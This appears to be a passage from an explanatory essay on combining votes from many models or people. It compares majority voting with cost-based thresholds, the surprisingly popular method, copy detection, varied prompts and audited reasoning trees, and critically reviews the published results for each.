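Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which judged claims against evidence, solutions to mathematics problems, programs, and answers to questions from TruthfulQA. They used half of the cases, with their answer key, to measure the models' approval rates and correlations, and chose the threshold with the lowest predicted loss for each panel. They tested these thresholds on the other half. The loss is the percentage of good cases rejected plus the percentage of bad cases accepted, with the second percentage weighted by how common and how harmful bad cases are.

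| How the panel sets its threshold | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| From costs and approval rates, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| From costs, approval rates and correlations | 50.77 |

About four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for costs, which would help even if all errors were independent. Including the correlations changed the threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss by only another 1.73 points. Li and Hai also found that repeated samples from one model were nearly useless as extra votes, since taking the majority of three samples reduced the loss by about 0.1 points.

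Changing the threshold mostly exchanges one kind of error for another. If a panel accepts any case with at least two approvals out of five, it will accept some good cases that a majority rule would have rejected, but also more bad ones. These good and bad cases have the same vote count, so the threshold can't separate them.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average, which they call the *surprisingly popular* answer.

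When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them. People who said no expected to be in the minority, presumably because they knew that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people don't know this. The average prediction for yes was therefore very high, and the actual share of yes votes was lower. The correct answer, no, was "surprisingly popular" because more people chose it than predicted.

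Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work by describing ideal respondents who know how popular each answer would be if it were true and if it were false, but don't know whether it is true. Each respondent uses their own opinion as evidence. The figures below are from their models of the Philadelphia question and of the question whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
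|---|---|---|
| Share of yes votes if yes is right | 95% | 67% |
| Share of yes votes if no is right | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share of yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
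| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

For example, someone who answers yes to the Philadelphia question is two thirds sure of it, and so predicts that ⅔ × 95% + ⅓ × 67% = 86% of people will vote yes. The two questions have the same votes and levels of confidence but different right answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can always be right, even with ideal respondents.

Let *a* be the share of yes votes if yes is right and *b* the share if no is right, with *a* greater than *b*. Respondents who are unsure which answer is right predict a share between *a* and *b*, so their average prediction also falls between the two. The actual share is then above the average prediction if yes is right and below it if no is right, even if the majority is wrong in one of these cases. The method succeeds if an answer is more popular when it is true than when it is false, and if the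 average prediction falls between those two levels of popularity.

Real people may not meet the second condition. Suppose a share *v* of people say yes, and everyone, whatever their answer, expects a share *c* of others to agree with them. The average prediction for yes is then *vc* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *c*), and the actual share exceeds it by

*v* − *vc* − (1 − *v*)(1 − *c*) = (1 − *c*)(2*v* − 1).

This is positive exactly when *v* is more than one half, so the surprisingly popular answer is always the majority's. The method can overturn a misconception only if the people who know the right answer also know that they are in the minority.

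The surprisingly popular method can also overturn a correct majority. If 80% of people know a fact but expect 85% to know it, the wrong answer is more popular than predicted, so the method selects it. When the available evidence is misleading, as with the innocent person's hair at the crime scene, the method can at best find the answer that fits the evidence.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items. Members of the public judged statements about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and laypeople judged the prices of artworks. Overall, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items with confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

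The benefit varied greatly with the subject. On state capitals, errors fell by 48%. State capitals are probably close to an ideal case, because someone who knows that a famous city isn't the capital can easily guess what others will think. On general knowledge, errors fell by only 14%. People mostly predicted a nearly even split on those questions, which makes the method behave much like a majority vote. For artworks, the method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, which partly corrected the professionals' tendency to assume unfamiliar works are cheap.

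The method was almost never wrong in simulations with ideal respondents and large samples. In the experiments, it left nearly four fifths of the majority's errors uncorrected, so the real respondents either lacked the evidence or predicted badly.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the method does not suit language models. They prove that, in their setting, a majority vote gives the right answer at least as large an expected advantage as the method does. They also suggest that capable models have less of the shared bias that the method corrects in people.

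However, they inferred what one model would predict about another from how often the two had agreed on other questions, rather than asking the models for predictions. If there are two possible answers and every pair of models agrees equally often, the formula above applies with *c* as the rate of agreement, so the method can never overturn the majority. The result is therefore little evidence of what would happen if each model had to predict the others' answers to the question at hand. A model that has read both that Harrisburg is the capital and that people often name Philadelphia might predict them quite well.

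Ai and colleagues propose other ways of using past agreement, including methods that estimate each model's accuracy without an answer key and then weight the votes. They report that these methods consistently beat majority voting on several tests, including general knowledge and a maternal health dataset. Their main proofs assume that models err independently given the right answer, but they also extend the theory to models that don't. When errors aren't independent, an algorithm that trusts whoever agrees most can go badly wrong, as the case of the specialists and laypeople shows.

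### Finding copies

In 2009, the computer scientists Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava proposed a way to detect which websites copy from others by comparing the claims they make. They argued mainly that shared false claims suggest copying more strongly than shared true ones.

The reason is that a fact can have many wrong values. Suppose two websites each give the right value for 80% of facts, and their errors are spread evenly over ten wrong values for each fact. The table compares two independent sites with a pair in which one site copied half of its facts from the other.

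| For a given fact, the sites give | If independent | If one copied half | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right value | 0.640 | 0.720 | × 1.1 |
| The same wrong value | 0.004 | 0.102 | × 25.5 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.178 | × 0.5 |

Independent sites would hardly ever make the same mistake, so even a few shared mistakes are strong evidence of copying. Agreement on the right value is weaker evidence, because each site may have found it independently. A program that detects the copies can discount them. In the earlier example, a misconception led by 19 sites to 18 because seven sites had copied one of the wrong pages. Without those copies, the right answer would lead by 18 to 12.

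The calculation fails when one mistake is popular. If 80% of independent writers believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, two independent sites both name Sydney with probability 0.64, and a pair in which one site copied half of its facts from the other does so with probability 0.72. These probabilities match those in the table for the right value, so sharing this mistake is an equally weak sign of copying. A shared value is stronger evidence of copying when it is rarer, and false values are often, but not always, rare. A program that assumed ten equally popular wrong values would misclassify people who share a misconception as copying each other.

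The program also has to work out which values are false. If it starts from the majority's answer, it will treat Sydney as correct and Canberra as a rare mistake. Two geography sites that correctly name Canberra would then look like copies because they share that apparent mistake, and the program would give their votes less weight.

### Varying the instructions

Another approach is to make the errors less alike. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in a competition with 50 difficult mathematics problems. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem eight times, and the final answer was the most common one, with slightly more weight on confident attempts. Normally, all eight attempts used the same prompt. In the mixed versions, some prompts instead told the model to start with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first.

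| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All standard (21 runs) | 39.3 on average, from 34 to 42 |
| Five standard, three others | 40 |
| Three standard, five others | 40 |
| Two standard, six others | 38 |

Nitarach reads this as evidence that more diversity makes performance worse. But each mixed version had only one run, and runs with the standard prompt typically differed from their average by 1.7 problems. The figures show neither benefit nor harm from mixed prompts. They also show that a single run can be misleading. When the prompt told the model to start by writing code, it solved 41 problems at first, then 38 and 34 in repeat runs.

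According to the paper, there was nothing left to gain because the attempts were already uncorrelated. Its calculation can't show this, because it estimates the model's competence on each problem from the same *N* attempts whose correlation it measures. If some attempts were right and others wrong, the result is always −1/(*N* − 1), whatever the model. The urn with ten balls had a correlation of −1/9 for the same reason, since every ball drawn changed what was left.

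New instructions probably don't give a model new knowledge. Kohli also found that rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the effective number of votes. Asking the nine models to write out their reasoning before answering made their errors more correlated and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Changing the model had a much larger effect. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, solved only 31 problems on average with the same number of attempts. The competition's organisers estimated that if gpt-oss-120b made twenty attempts at each problem, at least one would be right for about 45 or 46 of the 50. This is about six more than the vote's average score, so a method that could recognise a correct solution among wrong ones could score higher than the vote.

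### Examining reasons

Counting final answers ignores how the sources reached them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, use the reasoning instead. Usually three copies of a small model each write a solution, and the method then proceeds as follows:

- A program splits each solution into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing. The result is a tree that branches wherever the solutions diverge.
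- At each branching point, another model, the auditor, reads the shared steps before the split and the next few steps on each branch. It chooses the branch with the better reasoning.
- The program follows that branch to the next split and repeats the process until it reaches an answer.

In one of their examples, a problem about pizzas, most of the solutions were wrong. One branch had mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another had added a person called Kate who wasn't in the problem. The auditor rejected both and kept the correct minority solution. A mistake of this kind is visible in the text however many models make it, because merging puts repeated steps on one branch. (The auditor still sees how many solutions support each branch.)

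Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on problems with known answers for which at least one solution was right and one was wrong, to stop it from just following the majority. In their main tests, it solved about 3.2 percentage points more problems than a majority vote. They also looked separately at problems where the majority was right and those where only a minority was. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and AMC contains competition problems.

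| Percentage right | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A model judges the full solutions | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| A model solves the problem again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| Audited tree | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

On GSM8K, the auditor corrected about 65% of the problems that the majority vote got wrong, but introduced errors in about 3% of those that the vote got right. At these rates, it improves overall accuracy if there is more than one problem where only a minority is right for every 24 where the majority is right. On AMC, the ratio must be more than one for every ten.

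The comparison somewhat favours the auditor because it had special training. The judge's scores on minority-right problems also varied widely, from 6.7% on one test to 72.7% on the other, which is reason for some caution about the exact figures. The gains were smaller with a stronger model. Majority votes among copies of that model already solved 92% to 94% of the GSM8K problems, and auditing added only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

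Yang and colleagues point out that the method can't help if every solution contains the same mistake or none reaches the right answer. It is also less clear how it would help with facts that people simply remember. Someone who believes Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania may offer no reasoning to check, or may reason sensibly from the city's size and history.

### Reweighted votes and new information

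The table compares the results with the expectation that merely reweighting the same votes will fail and adding new information will succeed. It omits copy detection, which reweights votes by how much sources agree on other facts.

| Method | What it uses besides the votes on the question | Result compared with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | Votes on other questions | 1.3 points worse to 0.8 better |
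| Accuracy weights | Graded answers to other questions | 0 to 0.2 points better |
| Best single model | Graded answers to other questions | 0.2 points worse to 6.5 better |
| Adjusted threshold | Graded answers to other questions, costs of errors | 16% lower loss, mostly because of costs |
| Varied prompts | Differently prompted attempts by the same model | No clear difference |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Predictions of other people's answers | 21% fewer errors |
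| Audited tree | Reasoning, and an auditor trained on graded problems | About 3 points better |

The division fits most of the results, but not all. Varied prompts didn't help, even though they changed the votes. Following the best single model clearly beat the majority on three of Kohli's four sets, although this method only reweights the votes.

New information seems to help when it depends on the truth in a way that the votes don't. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who know that it is Harrisburg vote no but predict that most others will vote yes, which makes their predictions useful. A faulty step in a calculation is evidence against the answer even if most of the solutions contain the same step. But another attempt by the same model mostly repeats the answer it already tends to give, whatever the prompt.

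Graded answers to other questions add information about the sources, not about the question at hand. They help if one source is clearly better than the rest and stays better on new questions. They helped little on MNLI, where the models were about equally accurate and tended to fail on the same sentences.

These comparisons are rough because the tests used different questions and sources for each method. The two best results also come from the methods' inventors, on subjects that suited the methods. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to test them all on the same questions, including factual ones on which most sources share a misconception, and count both the correct and the wrong majorities that each method overturned.
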